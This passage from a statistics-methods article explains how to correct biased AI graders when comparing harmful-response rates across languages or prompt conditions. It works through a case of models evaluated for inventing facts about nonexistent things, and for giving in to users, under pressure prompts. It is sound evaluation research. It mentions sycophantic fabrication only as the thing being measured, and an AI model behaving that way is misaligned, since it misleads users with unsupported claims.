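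Validation samples in epidemiology sometimes have this kind of imbalance. *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios* (Burstyn and Luta, 2025) reanalyses a study that compared women's reports of night-shift work with payroll records for 1,800 healthy women but only 225 with breast cancer. Sensitivity was estimated from the 464 healthy women and 58 patients who had worked nights. If about 15% of women in both groups had worked nights, the 225 patients would account for almost nine tenths of the variance that validation error adds to the corrected difference between the groups. Splitting the same 2,025 women equally between the groups would have cut that variance by more than half, although there may not have been enough patients available.

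The original study treated the error rates as exact and reported a corrected odds ratio of 1.05, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.16. When Burstyn and Luta allowed for uncertainty in the error rates, the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.71.

### Sampling by the grader's label

An evaluator can also sample flagged and unflagged responses separately within each group. People label a fixed number of each, and the evaluator weights the results by the shares of flagged and unflagged responses in the whole group. The labels can then be used in the correction based on predictive values, or in the average-error correction if that correction uses the same weights.

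The best number of labels for each stratum is proportional to its share of the group times the standard deviation of the human labels within it. This product is 0.22 × 0.39, or 0.085, for flagged English responses and 0.123 for unflagged ones. In the second language, it is 0.086 for flagged responses and 0.245 for unflagged ones. The table compares this allocation with alternatives, with the rates corrected using predictive values in every case.

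| How the 400 labels are split | English: flagged, unflagged | Second language: flagged, unflagged | Margin around the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in proportion to traffic | 79, 281 | 10, 30 | ±10.9 |
| Mostly flagged responses | 150, 50 | 150, 50 | ±8.3 |
| Equal numbers in all four strata | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | ±6.5 |
| Random, 200 per language | 44, 156 | 49, 151 | ±6.2 |
| Best allocation | 63, 91 | 64, 182 | ±6.0 |

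Reviewing mostly flagged responses, as a safety team might naturally do, loses nearly all the benefit of having a grader. With 200 random labels per language and no grader, the margin would be ±8.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from harmful responses in the second language that the grader failed to flag. The best allocation puts 182 of the 400 labels on unflagged responses in that language, but it is only slightly better than a random sample.

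Stratifying by grader label helps more when harm is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the grader catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 57 others. A random sample of 200 would include about 19 flagged responses. The best allocation of 200 labels includes 67 flagged responses and reduces the error as much as labeling 330 random responses would.

Even then, sensitivity is still hard to estimate, because the ten missed harmful responses are scattered among 903 unflagged ones. If people label 100 of the 903, they will find about one miss, and each miss they find represents about nine among all the unflagged responses. The estimated sensitivity will be about 100%, 82%, 69% or 60% if they find none, one, two or three misses, even if the number of harmful responses among the flagged ones is known exactly.

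Calculating sensitivity without the weights gives the wrong answer. If people labeled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses in the second language, they would find about 86 harmful responses among the flagged and 12 among the unflagged. The grader's sensitivity would appear to be 86 out of 98, or 88%. Weighting each label by the number of responses it represents gives the correct 70%.

If the grader gives scores, the evaluator can use more than two strata. Fisch and colleagues divided responses into ten strata by score and used the grader's confidence to estimate how many labels each stratum needed. If that confidence is misplaced, the allocation is less efficient but the result isn't biased. On a set of machine-written summaries, 300 human labels with this method gave about the same precision as 600 without a grader. Some of that gain came from the grader and the strata, and a smaller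 amount came from the allocation.

### Oversampling suspicious responses

The evaluator can give every response its own probability of being labelled instead of using a few strata. For example, people might label half of the responses that open with a warning and then help, and one in 20 of the rest. The evaluator records these probabilities and weights each labelled response by the inverse of its probability, so each response of the first kind counts twice and each of the second kind counts 20 times. The design-based correction of Egami and colleagues uses these weighted labels.

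The margin of error is smallest when the probability of labeling a response is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes this as the continuous version of Neyman allocation. For yes-or-no labels, the expected squared error is the chance that the grader is wrong about that response. Suppose a grader is wrong 10% of the time, and the evaluator can split the responses into a half where it is wrong 2% of the time and a half where it is wrong 18% of the time. The square roots are 0.14 and 0.42, so people should label responses in the second half three times as often. This takes 20% fewer labels than labeling both halves at the same rate, for the same margin of error.

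The design does badly when the suspicions about where the grader errs are wrong. If the grader's worst errors are among responses that had a one-in-20 chance of being labelled, each one that people find counts as 20, which adds two percentage points to the estimated rate in a group of 1,000. A method that labels only the responses where the grader is least confident misses every error among the rest, because they have no chance of being chosen.

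Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, include the cost of the grader in the calculation. With a single labelling rate for all responses, the best rate is:

√(cost ratio × disagreement rate / (true rate × (1 − true rate) − disagreement rate))

The cost ratio is the price of a grader's label divided by the price of a human label. If it is 1/100, people should label about 8% of responses in English and 12% in the second language. The formula is for estimating one rate at a time, but it suggests that the evaluator in the running example, who has people label 20%, should run the grader on more responses if more are available.

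They also tested a version that varies the rate from response to response. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, it reached a set level of accuracy for about 40% of the cost of using only the expensive labels. However, the expensive labels there came from repeated verdicts by a larger model, not from people, and the settings came from earlier comparisons between other models. The gains were smaller when the method first labelled 200 responses to learn its settings, which would use half of a 400-label budget. On a question-answering test with human labels, varying the rate was only slightly better than the best single rate.

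Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that choosing which responses to label helps less when the labels are yes-or-no. If a grader is nearly always right, there are few errors to predict, and if it is wrong equally often on all kinds of responses, no kind is more useful to label than another. On real data, the gains were also limited because the grader's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor.

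Targeting can improve the estimate for one group and worsen the estimates for others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates how polite or offensive people of different ages find a text, so the groups here are groups of raters. Its method starts with randomly sampled labels, identifies the people whose ratings the language model predicts worst, and then collects more ratings from them.

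For politeness, people over 50 gave 12.2 ratings on average instead of 9.2, and their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. But the average error over all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points. For offensiveness, the error for people over 50 fell from 5.6 to 5.2 points, while the overall average rose from 3.9 to 6.0. With only 20 trials, some of this could be chance. The gap between two groups depends on both estimates, so the estimated gap can become less precise even when the estimate for the group with the larger error improves.

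Sampling method made little difference in a larger comparison, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, using labels from 18 models. It compared random samples, samples of the texts the model was least sure about, and samples aimed at predicted errors. How researchers used the human labels mattered much more. Mixing them with uncorrected model labels gave false findings in 30% to 38% of cases with no real difference, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. Corrections also reduced false findings, but they missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did.

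*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample of responses for people to label, grouped by the grader's scores, and adding complexity only if it improves the result enough to justify its full cost. This seems right for most comparisons between groups, since a complicated design can also fail in more ways.

### Using a pilot to decide the allocation

The best allocation depends on error rates that the evaluator doesn't know yet. In a two-stage design, people label a small random sample from every stratum, and the evaluator uses the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the strata. The evaluator also includes these first labels in the final estimate, with the same stratum weights and correction as the rest.

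Small pilots can give badly wrong allocations. A pilot of 40 English labels would include about 31 unflagged responses, with a 45% chance that none would be harmful. The estimated standard deviation for the unflagged stratum would then be zero, and the formula would allocate no more labels to it, even though it contains all the missed harm. One remedy is to set a minimum number of labels for each stratum. Another is to add one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless response before calculating, which here gives a standard deviation of 0.17, close to the true 0.16.

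Lee and colleagues designed a pilot for the Rogan-Gladen correction. They divide the labels between truly harmful and truly harmless responses, and the pilot has about ten of each. The evaluator adds an imaginary right and wrong verdict to each set, estimates the error rates, and calculates:

harmful responses to label = total labels / (1 + (1 / judged rate − 1) × √(false-alarm rate / miss rate))

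The formula is an approximation for accurate graders. With the true error rates and 200 labels, it gives 57 harmful responses to label in English and 89 in the second language, compared with about 40 and 60 in random samples. This would reduce the margin around the gap from ±9.2 to ±8.9 points. With a pilot of ten, the allocation is rough. For a grader that got seven of the ten harmful responses right in the second language, the formula would give 79 harmful responses to label if the grader also got all ten harmless ones right, and 63 if it got nine right.

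In their simulations, this allocation gave shorter intervals than equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. But a real evaluator doesn't know which responses are harmful until people have labelled them. Finding 89 harmful responses in the second language would mean labelling about 300 random responses, not 200. Taking them from the responses the grader flagged would be quicker, but would make its sensitivity look too high unless the evaluator weighted the results. The method is most useful when the true labels are known in advance, as in an external set or a collection of responses written to be harmful.

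### Labelling the same items in every group

If a test uses the same prompts in each language, people can label the responses to the same random sample of prompts in both. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the grader's error in one language from its error in the other, then uses the average difference to correct the measured gap between the languages. If the grader tends to make the same mistake in both languages, much of that error cancels in the subtraction.

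In the running example with 200 prompts, the labels alone contribute a margin of ±5.9 points to the average-error correction if the grader's errors are unrelated across languages. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 across languages, the margin falls to ±5.0 points, and people would need about 28% fewer labels to reach ±5.9.

Arawjo stresses that pairing works only if each chosen item has a human label in every group. If a reviewer skips a difficult Japanese response, the evaluator has to drop the English response to the same prompt too. In Arawjo's simulations, paired tests were also the most robust when the items were not a random sample. Comparisons between topics can't be paired because topics don't share prompts. A bilingual reviewer who reads both responses together may give them the same label out of habit, so each should appear separately and in random order.

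### Repeated prompts and many groups

Evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt, and a grader that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others. The number of independent labels that would give the same precision is:

effective labels = labels / (1 + (labels per prompt − 1) × correlation)

If people label five responses to each of 40 prompts, and the grader's errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 labels provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. Labelling one response to each of 200 prompts avoids this loss. If the test has only 40 prompts, labelling more responses to each one adds little information, and the evaluator should calculate the margin of error from per-prompt averages.

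With many groups, the best split depends on which comparisons matter. Suppose an evaluator compares nine languages with English, and the grader is about equally reliable in all ten. English appears in all nine comparisons, so it should get three times as many labels as each other language, three being the square root of nine. With 400 labels, English gets 100 and each other language gets about 33. The label variance of each comparison is then 20% lower than with 40 labels in every language.

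A sample of about 40 labels gives a noisy estimate of a grader's bias. Partial pooling reduces the noise by moving each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest. Suppose the grader's average bias over ten languages is −3 points, and the true biases vary around that with a standard deviation of 4. If 40 labels in one language give an estimate of −12 with a standard error of 5.5, partial pooling changes it to about −6. The pooled estimate will usually be closer to the truth. But if the true bias in that language is −12, the pooled estimate is only about half as large as it should be, so the evaluator should report the unpooled estimate too.

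### Hiding the grader's verdict from reviewers

Reviewers shouldn't see the grader's label, because they may defer to it. If they defer on a third of the responses the grader got wrong, the measured bias shrinks by a third in both languages of the running example. The corrected gap is then 7.5 points instead of 10, and collecting more labels this way won't bring it closer to the truth.

A stratified sample can reveal the grader's labels even if nobody displays them. Reviewers who receive a batch of unflagged responses will soon expect all of them to be harmless, so the evaluator should mix the strata. When the groups are models or prompts, the evaluator should also hide which one produced each response. Reviewers can't avoid knowing a response's language, but if more than one person labels some of the responses in each language, the evaluator can check whether a gap depends on a single strict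 reviewer.

### When old labels stop being enough

The human labels are still valid if the evaluator replaces the grader or edits its instructions. The evaluator can run the new grader on the same validation sample and recalculate the error rates without paying reviewers again. The new rates are reliable only if nobody used those labels to choose or improve the new grader. Companies sometimes update the models they offer, so rerunning the grader on the stored sample before each test is also worthwhile. If its verdicts have changed, the old error rates no longer apply.

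Changing the rubric can make the human labels out of date. If the new rubric counts a response as harmful when it gives a warning and then helps, people have to recheck any response the change could affect. The grader should receive the same new definition, or the correction will treat the difference between the two rubrics as grader error.

When the tested model changes, the old labeled sample becomes an external one. It can help the evaluator decide how to divide new labels among the groups, but the new model may write in a style that the grader misjudges, or fail in different languages. Directly checking the grader's errors on the new model therefore requires a new random sample from each group. To limit labeling, the evaluator can start with a small sample and add to it if the margin of error around the estimated gap between groups is too wide for the decision.

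## A worked case: pressure prompts about things that do not exist

Crayton used many of these methods on an alignment evaluation that tests whether models make things up under pressure. Six models answered 180 questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions. A neutral prompt might ask the model to reconsider its answer, while a pressure prompt might insist that the film really exists. The groups being compared are the prompt conditions, and a response is labeled positive if it makes an unsupported factual claim.

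Tests like this are common, but researchers rarely check the graders separately for each group. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found that six models treated invented terms as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether the term existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. It checked its grader against four people on 120 responses, pooled over all the prompt types. The grader did well, but 120 pooled responses can't show whether it erred equally on both questions. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models on how long they resist a user who keeps disagreeing, but checked the grader on responses from only one of them.

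### Two audits of one grader

Crayton's grader applied fixed rules to the clear responses and sent the unclear ones to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another model, Mistral Large 3, produced the reference labels. A third model, MiniMax M3, served as a second rater and labelled some of the same responses.

The first audit covered 550 responses chosen to expose failures, and the grader's F1 was 0.669. The second covered 288 responses, eight from each model under each prompt, and F1 was 0.916. About three quarters of the difference came from sensitivity, which was 66% in the first audit and 97% in the second. Most of the rest came from the larger share of unsupported claims in the second sample (43% against 31%), because F1 rises with that share. The false-positive rate barely changed, at 14% in the first audit and 11% in the second.

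The grader undercounted unsupported claims by about one point in the audit of hard cases but overcounted them by about five points in the audit of the balanced sample. Someone with only the hard-case audit would have corrected the results in the wrong direction.

The hard audit does show that the two parts of the grader err in opposite directions. The rules overcounted unsupported claims by about 4 points on the responses they handled, and the language model undercounted them by about 6 points on the rest. The language model's larger error doesn't make it the worse grader, because it got the harder responses. But the grader's bias under each prompt will depend on the share of unclear responses, since those go to the language model.

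Crayton's published figures are enough to work out the balanced audit's counts for each prompt, with 48 responses in every row:

| Prompt | Unsupported claims, by reference label | Missed by grader | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | Signed bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 0 | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 10 | 3 | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 23 | 0 | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
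| Existence | 16 | 1 | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 20 | 0 | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
| Authority | 28 | 0 | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | +2.1 |

If these estimates are right, the biases would add almost 19 points to a comparison between Spontaneous and Soft cue, but the estimates come from very few responses. Crayton tested whether all six false-positive rates could be equal and got a p-value of 0.105, so differences this large would turn up about one time in ten if the rates were equal. The largest difference, between Soft cue and Spontaneous, had a p-value of 0.157 after adjustment for the 15 possible pairs. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 292 negative responses per prompt, and the audit had between 20 and 38.

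Crayton also ran Claude Sonnet 5 as an alternative grader on the same 288 responses. It wrongly flagged one Spontaneous response, compared with seven for the original grader, so the worst figure in the table may reflect that grader more than the prompt. Under Existence, each grader wrongly flagged three responses. The original grader flagged replies that declined to answer or asked for context, while Claude flagged replies that speculated about what the invented thing might be.

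### The same questions under different prompts

The third audit measured the error in the gap directly. Crayton took 300 matched items, each one model answering one question, and collected reference labels for the responses to four prompts: Neutral, Confidence, Certainty-only and Existence×Directness. The last two were not among the six prompts in the balanced audit, so its F1 of 0.916 provided no evidence about them.

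The grader found 28 more unsupported claims under Certainty-only than under Neutral, a difference of 9.3 percentage points. The reference rater found seven more, a difference of 2.3 points with an interval that included zero. The grader therefore overstated the difference by 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. The prompt could still have a small effect, but the evaluation no longer provides good evidence of one.

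Two other gaps kept their direction. The table gives each rater's gaps in points, with two checks on how easily a gap could disappear. The first is the smallest number of labels, out of 600, that would have to change to bring the first rater's gap to zero. The second is the range of possible gaps if the first rater's rate for each prompt could be off by up to five points.

| Gap | First rater | Second rater | Label changes | Range |
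|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +2.3 | +2.3 | 7 | −7.7 to +12.3 |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +7.0 | +10.7 | 21 | −3.0 to +17.0 |
| Confidence minus Existence×Directness | −16.7 | −19.0 | 50 | −26.7 to −6.7 |

Only the last gap keeps its sign across the whole range. The five-point allowance is illustrative, but it is close to the 4.75% of responses on which the two raters disagreed.

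The grader's gap between Confidence and Neutral was 11.3 points, which is 4.3 points higher than the first rater's and only 0.6 higher than the second's. Crayton concludes that the effect is real but that the grader mismeasured it. It seems fairly safe to say the effect is real, since both raters found a clear gap, but whether the grader mismeasured it depends on which rater is right.

### A correction that depends on a few labels

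Crayton also tried correcting this gap with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using each prompt's own error rates from the balanced audit. The published figures imply judged rates of about 51% under Confidence and 40% under Neutral. In the balanced audit the grader missed nothing under either prompt, so only the false-positive rates matter:

- Confidence: (51.0 − 17.9) / 0.821, or about 40%
- Neutral: (39.7 − 4.0) / 0.960, or about 37%

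The corrected gap is 3.2 points, which is closer to the first rater's 7.0 than the raw gap of 11.3 was. But the 95% interval runs from −14.6 to +19.7, and the estimated probability that the gap is positive is only 68.5%.

The false-positive rate under Confidence comes from only five mistakes in 28 responses. With four mistakes, the corrected gap would be 5.7 points, and with six, it would be 0.5 points. One more or one fewer mistake under Neutral would shift the result by about as much. The interval also allows for some missed claims, although the audit found none under either prompt.

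The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates were the same in the balanced audit and on the 300 matched items. It is unnecessary here because the reference rater had already labelled all 300 items under both prompts. It would be more useful to an evaluator who could not label every item, but they would need far more than 48 labels per prompt.

### How good are the reference labels?

The study's biggest weakness is that no human labelled anything. Crayton acknowledges this, and chose raters from model families that were neither tested nor used as graders. Still, two language models can agree because they make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if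 their errors were independent. If both of Crayton's raters tend to wrongly accept the same kind of claim under Certainty-only, their matching figures of 2.3 points are both too low.

The second rater also skipped the Spontaneous and Soft cue responses in the balanced audit, so the 33.3% false-positive rate under Spontaneous is based on one model's labels for 21 responses.

The Existence prompt has a different problem because it allows the model to answer hypothetically. A model that describes what an invented film might be about is following instructions, so it's unclear whether the description should count as an unsupported claim. Crayton therefore does not report the comparison between Authority and Existence. Better labels wouldn't make the comparison valid, because the two prompts test different things.

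Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, shows how large an error can come from an unclear definition. Teams of three agents planned a trip, and one agent had the wrong destination. The grader counted any mention of a wrong fact as a false statement, even when an agent was pointing out that a teammate had the wrong city. When every agent could read the others' messages, the judged rate of false statements rose by 26.5 points, which looked like an error spreading through the team. Three language models then relabelled the outputs, counting only what each agent asserted as its own view, and the difference was −2.1 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +0.4. No human has checked these labels yet either, and in later trials the sign of the small remaining difference depended on whether one grader or two had to find an error. The definition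 still produced most of the 26.5-point effect, and a more capable grader with the same instructions would probably have reproduced it.

### The protocol and its price

Crayton turns the case into a protocol for every gap an evaluator plans to report:

1. Before seeing results, fix the positive label, the two prompts, the way responses are paired and the largest acceptable error in the gap.
2. Draw a random or balanced audit sample from both conditions, and keep any search for failures separate.
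3. Have two raters label a stated subset independently, without knowing the hypothesis or the grader's labels.
4. Publish the two-by-two table for each condition, and for each part of a mixed grader.
5. Compare the grader's gap with the reference gap on the same items.
6. Decide whether to keep the claim, weaken it, reject it or withhold it.
7. Repeat the validation if the prompts, models, grader or raters change.

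In step 6, an evaluator rejects a claim when a reliable paired audit contradicts it, and withholds the claim when the audit is inconclusive. Crayton applied this rule to custom graders for two other pressure tests. One test was based on *GaslightBench*, which uses flattery and false citations to pressure models into abandoning simple facts. The grader's F1 for that test ranged from 0.11 under one prompt to 0.93 under another, so Crayton withheld all of its results.

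The other was based on the multi-turn test by Hong and colleagues. The grader caught 36% of the cases where a model gave in under the neutral prompt and 69% under the prompt that asserted the falsehood. By the reference labels, models gave in on 61% of turns under the neutral prompt and 82% under the other, a gap of 21 points. The grader's misses alone would widen that gap to 35 points. Crayton kept only a weaker claim based on the reference labels, that models gave in at some point in all 60 dialogues that asserted the falsehood and in 49 of the 60 neutral ones. Neither result applies to the published tests, which use their own graders.

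The paired audit used 2,400 ratings, two for each of 1,200 responses, and the balanced audit used another 384. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost of labelling a short TikTok comment at $0.083 for a person and $0.001 for a language model. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), online workers earned £15 an hour and labelled 48 items in about an hour, or roughly $0.42 per item. At those prices, all 2,784 ratings would cost about $3 from language models and between $230 and $1,200 from people, though people would need more time to check a long answer than they did for these tasks.

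So human labels were affordable, at least for the most important comparison. Having one person label all 300 items under both Certainty-only and Neutral would take 600 ratings and cost about $50 to $250. The labels would need checking. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, workers who described themselves as skilled in English were right only 68.5% of the time, no better than those who didn't, while a majority vote of workers and local students was right 86.2% of the time.

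Crayton recommends starting with a paired audit just large enough to confirm or reject the direction of the gap, and collecting more labels only if the evaluator needs a correction. Establishing how the error rates differ takes many more labels. If negative responses are as common under each of the six prompts as they were in the balanced audit, finding 292 per prompt would take about 3,200 labels from a single rater.

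## When trusted labels are few, missing or uneven

The corrections so far assume the reference labels are correct. But some groups, such as speakers of less common languages, may have few qualified reviewers. If those reviewers make more mistakes, the correction adds their mistakes to the measured gap. Other groups have no trusted labels. In both cases, an evaluator can still learn something about the gap, though often only a range of possible values.

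### Reviewers who err unequally

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models on harmful requests in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the grader. To check the grader, native speakers labelled 100 responses in each language except Swahili, for which the study had no annotator. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish, 0.76 in Chinese, and between 0.70 and 0.72 in German, Korean, Telugu, Arabic, Turkish and Bengali.

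These figures can be converted into error rates if we assume that two reviewers each mislabel the same share of harmful and harmless responses, that their mistakes are independent, and that half the responses are harmful. Alpha then equals the square of Youden's J, so an alpha of 0.86 means that each reviewer is wrong about 4% of the time, and 0.70 means about 8%. With 100 responses per language, chance could explain much of this difference. Alpha also doesn't reveal mistakes that reviewers share, or whether they mostly miss harm or mostly see harm that isn't there.

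When reviewers are less accurate for one group than another, correcting the grader with their labels can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful in both English and a second language, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both. The judged rate is 22.0% in each language, so the raw gap is correctly zero. The reviewers wrongly label 2% of harmless responses harmful in both languages, but they catch 95% of the harmful responses in English and only 75% in the second language. By their labels, 20.6% of English responses and 16.6% of second-language responses are harmful. With random samples from each language, both the Rogan-Gladen correction and the average-error correction reproduce the reviewers' rates, so the corrected gap is −4 points.

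The same labels would make the grader's specificity look unequal, at 0.94 in English and 0.90 in the second language, because harmful responses that the grader caught and the reviewers missed would count as false alarms.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates estimated from imperfect human labels measure agreement with the annotator, not correctness. If the evaluator knows the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen formula can correct the reviewers' rate too. In the second language this gives (16.6 − 2.0) / 0.73, or 20%. The evaluator can also recover the grader's true error rates if the grader and the reviewers make mistakes independently. If both tend to miss responses that open with a warning, the corrected estimate will still overstate the grader's sensitivity.

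Label errors that are equally common in every group can still distort a metric more for a small group. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels without changing the model. They measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. On every dataset, the flipped labels changed this measure more for the smallest group than for the largest.

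### Having an expert check the reviewers

Reviewers' error rates are rarely known in advance, but an expert can check some of their labels. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction that weights each trusted label by the inverse of its chance of being collected. In the extended version, the grader labels every response, reviewers label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of that sample. The evaluator first applies the original correction to the reviewers' labels, using the expert's labels as the reference and predicting them from the reviewers' labels, the grader's label and other information about the response. The evaluator then uses the corrected labels in place of trusted labels to correct the grader.

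Suppose two reviewers label the same 200 of 1,000 responses. An expert then checks 80% of their disagreements and 20% of their agreements. Each error the expert finds among the disagreements represents 1 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25 responses in the full set, and each error among the agreements represents 1 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 25. The expert has to check some agreements because both reviewers can make the same mistake, and nothing else would reveal it.

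Chew and Williams simulated sets of 50,000 items, with reviewers labelling about a tenth of them. When they treated the reviewers' majority label as the truth, the average estimate of the overall rate was within a percentage point of the true rate. But the estimated effect of one item characteristic on that rate was at least 41% too small, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. Reviewers' errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled in the overall rate but still shrank the differences between items, so an accurate overall rate is weak evidence that an estimated gap is accurate.

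The three-level method removed nearly all of this bias. Compared with using the expert's labels alone, it also reduced the typical error by 17% when the reviewers were good and by 10% when they were mediocre. When the reviewers and the automated labels were both poor and the expert checked few responses, the ordinary reviews added almost nothing.

They also tried the method on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. According to a separate panel of crowdworkers, the odds that a comment was a personal attack were about 0.24 times as high for logged-in editors as for others, after adjusting for features such as comment length. Corrections based on the majority label of two crowdworkers gave a figure of about 0.34, which understates the difference. The three-level method came very close to the panel's figure, although the panel's labels could also be wrong.

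The method passes on any bias in the expert's labels. A test in several languages will probably need different experts, and a strict expert in one language would again create a false gap. One check is to have the experts label translations of the same responses. Any difference between languages would then come from the experts or the translations.

### Mistakes and disagreements about harm

Two reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake. If the rubric forbids instructions for picking a lock, a reviewer who passes a response containing them has made an error that an expert can correct. But if the rubric doesn't cover general advice about lock mechanisms, two careful reviewers can reasonably reach different verdicts.

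*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) treats labeling errors and ambiguous texts separately. Researchers correct labels that break the coding instructions. For texts with several defensible labels, they calculate the result under every defensible choice and report the full range, called ambiguity-aware bounds.

Suppose 18% of English responses are clearly harmful and another 4% are ambiguous, while in a second language 22% are clearly harmful and 10% are ambiguous. The rate of harmful responses is then between 18% and 22% in English and between 22% and 32% in the second language. If each ambiguous response could be either harmful or harmless, the gap is between 0 and 14 percentage points. If the responses are all ambiguous for the same reason, such as uncertainty about whether a warning excuses the advice that follows, a single rule should apply in both languages.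 The gap is 10 points if the rule counts them as harmful and 4 points if it doesn't.

Reviewers in different countries may also apply different norms on purpose, for example because advice that is legal in one country is a crime in another. Evaluators should give all reviewers the same rubric if they want to compare how often responses in each language break a common rule, but let the rubrics differ if they want to compare how often users get responses that their own society considers harmful. Averaging the reviewers' votes would measure neither difference.

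### Inferring error rates from agreement between graders

Medical researchers often compare diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. They use latent-class models, which treat each patient's true condition as unknown and estimate the tests' error rates from how often the tests agree. Dawid and Skene published such a method for human observers in 1979, and Hui and Walter published one for diagnostic tests in 1980.

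The same method works for two graders that label the same responses. If their errors are independent, the share of responses that both flag is:

sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B × true rate + false-alarm rate of A × false-alarm rate of B × (1 − true rate)

Similar formulas give the shares of responses that only A flags, only B flags, or neither flags. The four shares add up to 100%, so each language gives three independent quantities, and two languages give six. If each grader has the same error rates in both languages, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two true rates. The equations then usually have a solution if the true rates differ.

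*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists these conditions, including the assumption that the tests have the same properties in every population. An evaluator worried about differential error can't take that assumption for granted. If both graders' error rates can differ between languages, there are ten unknowns and still only six quantities to estimate them from.

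Sometimes the equations give an impossible value, which shows that the assumption of equal error rates across groups is wrong. In the running example, the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 in English and 0.70 in the second language. Suppose a second grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 in both languages. If we assume that each grader's error rates are the same in both languages, the equations give true rates of 46% and 53% instead of 20% and 30%, and an impossible specificity of 1.26 for the second grader.

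Smaller differences can leave no sign in the results. If both graders were five points less sensitive in the second language than in English, the equations would give plausible error rates and estimate the true rates at 28% and 38%. The gap would be nearly right in this case, but both estimates would be about eight points too high.

A third grader makes it possible to analyse each language separately. Three graders can produce eight patterns of labels, which supply seven independent quantities for seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and one true rate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show how this works. If errors are independent, any two graders' labels are related only because both depend on the truth:

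covariance of two graders = true rate × (1 − true rate) × J of the first × J of the second

The three pairs of graders give three such equations. A fourth equation, from how the three labels vary together, shows whether harmful responses are more or less common than harmless ones. If every grader is better than chance, these equations determine the true rate and all the error rates without human labels or the assumption that error rates are equal across languages.

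### Graders that share mistakes

The three-grader method fails if the graders' errors are related. Suppose a third of the harmful responses in the second language, but none of those in English, open with a warning, and all three graders treat these responses exactly as they treat harmless ones. The model will then fit the graders' labels perfectly but estimate the harmful rate in the second language at 20% instead of the true 30%. That matches the English rate, so the 10-point gap disappears.

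Different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, nine votes are equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

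Some of those items also divided the human annotators, so a clear safety rubric might produce fewer shared errors. But the panel was also worth about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Weighting the votes by Dawid and Skene's method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't remove the shared errors.

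Asking one model the same question many times has the same problem, because a mistake the model makes every time looks like a correct answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a latent-class model for correlated repeated judgments. This method requires only that the grader accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is a weaker condition than majority voting needs. The smallest grader in the study accepted 79% of wrong answers, so a majority vote would usually accept them too.

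Epidemiologists can allow for some shared errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* models four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measure the same biological process, so the model includes extra terms for their shared errors. Four tests supply 15 quantities for estimating nine basic unknowns, so a few extra terms can be estimated too. With three graders, none can be, so an evaluator would have to get the size of the shared errors from another source.

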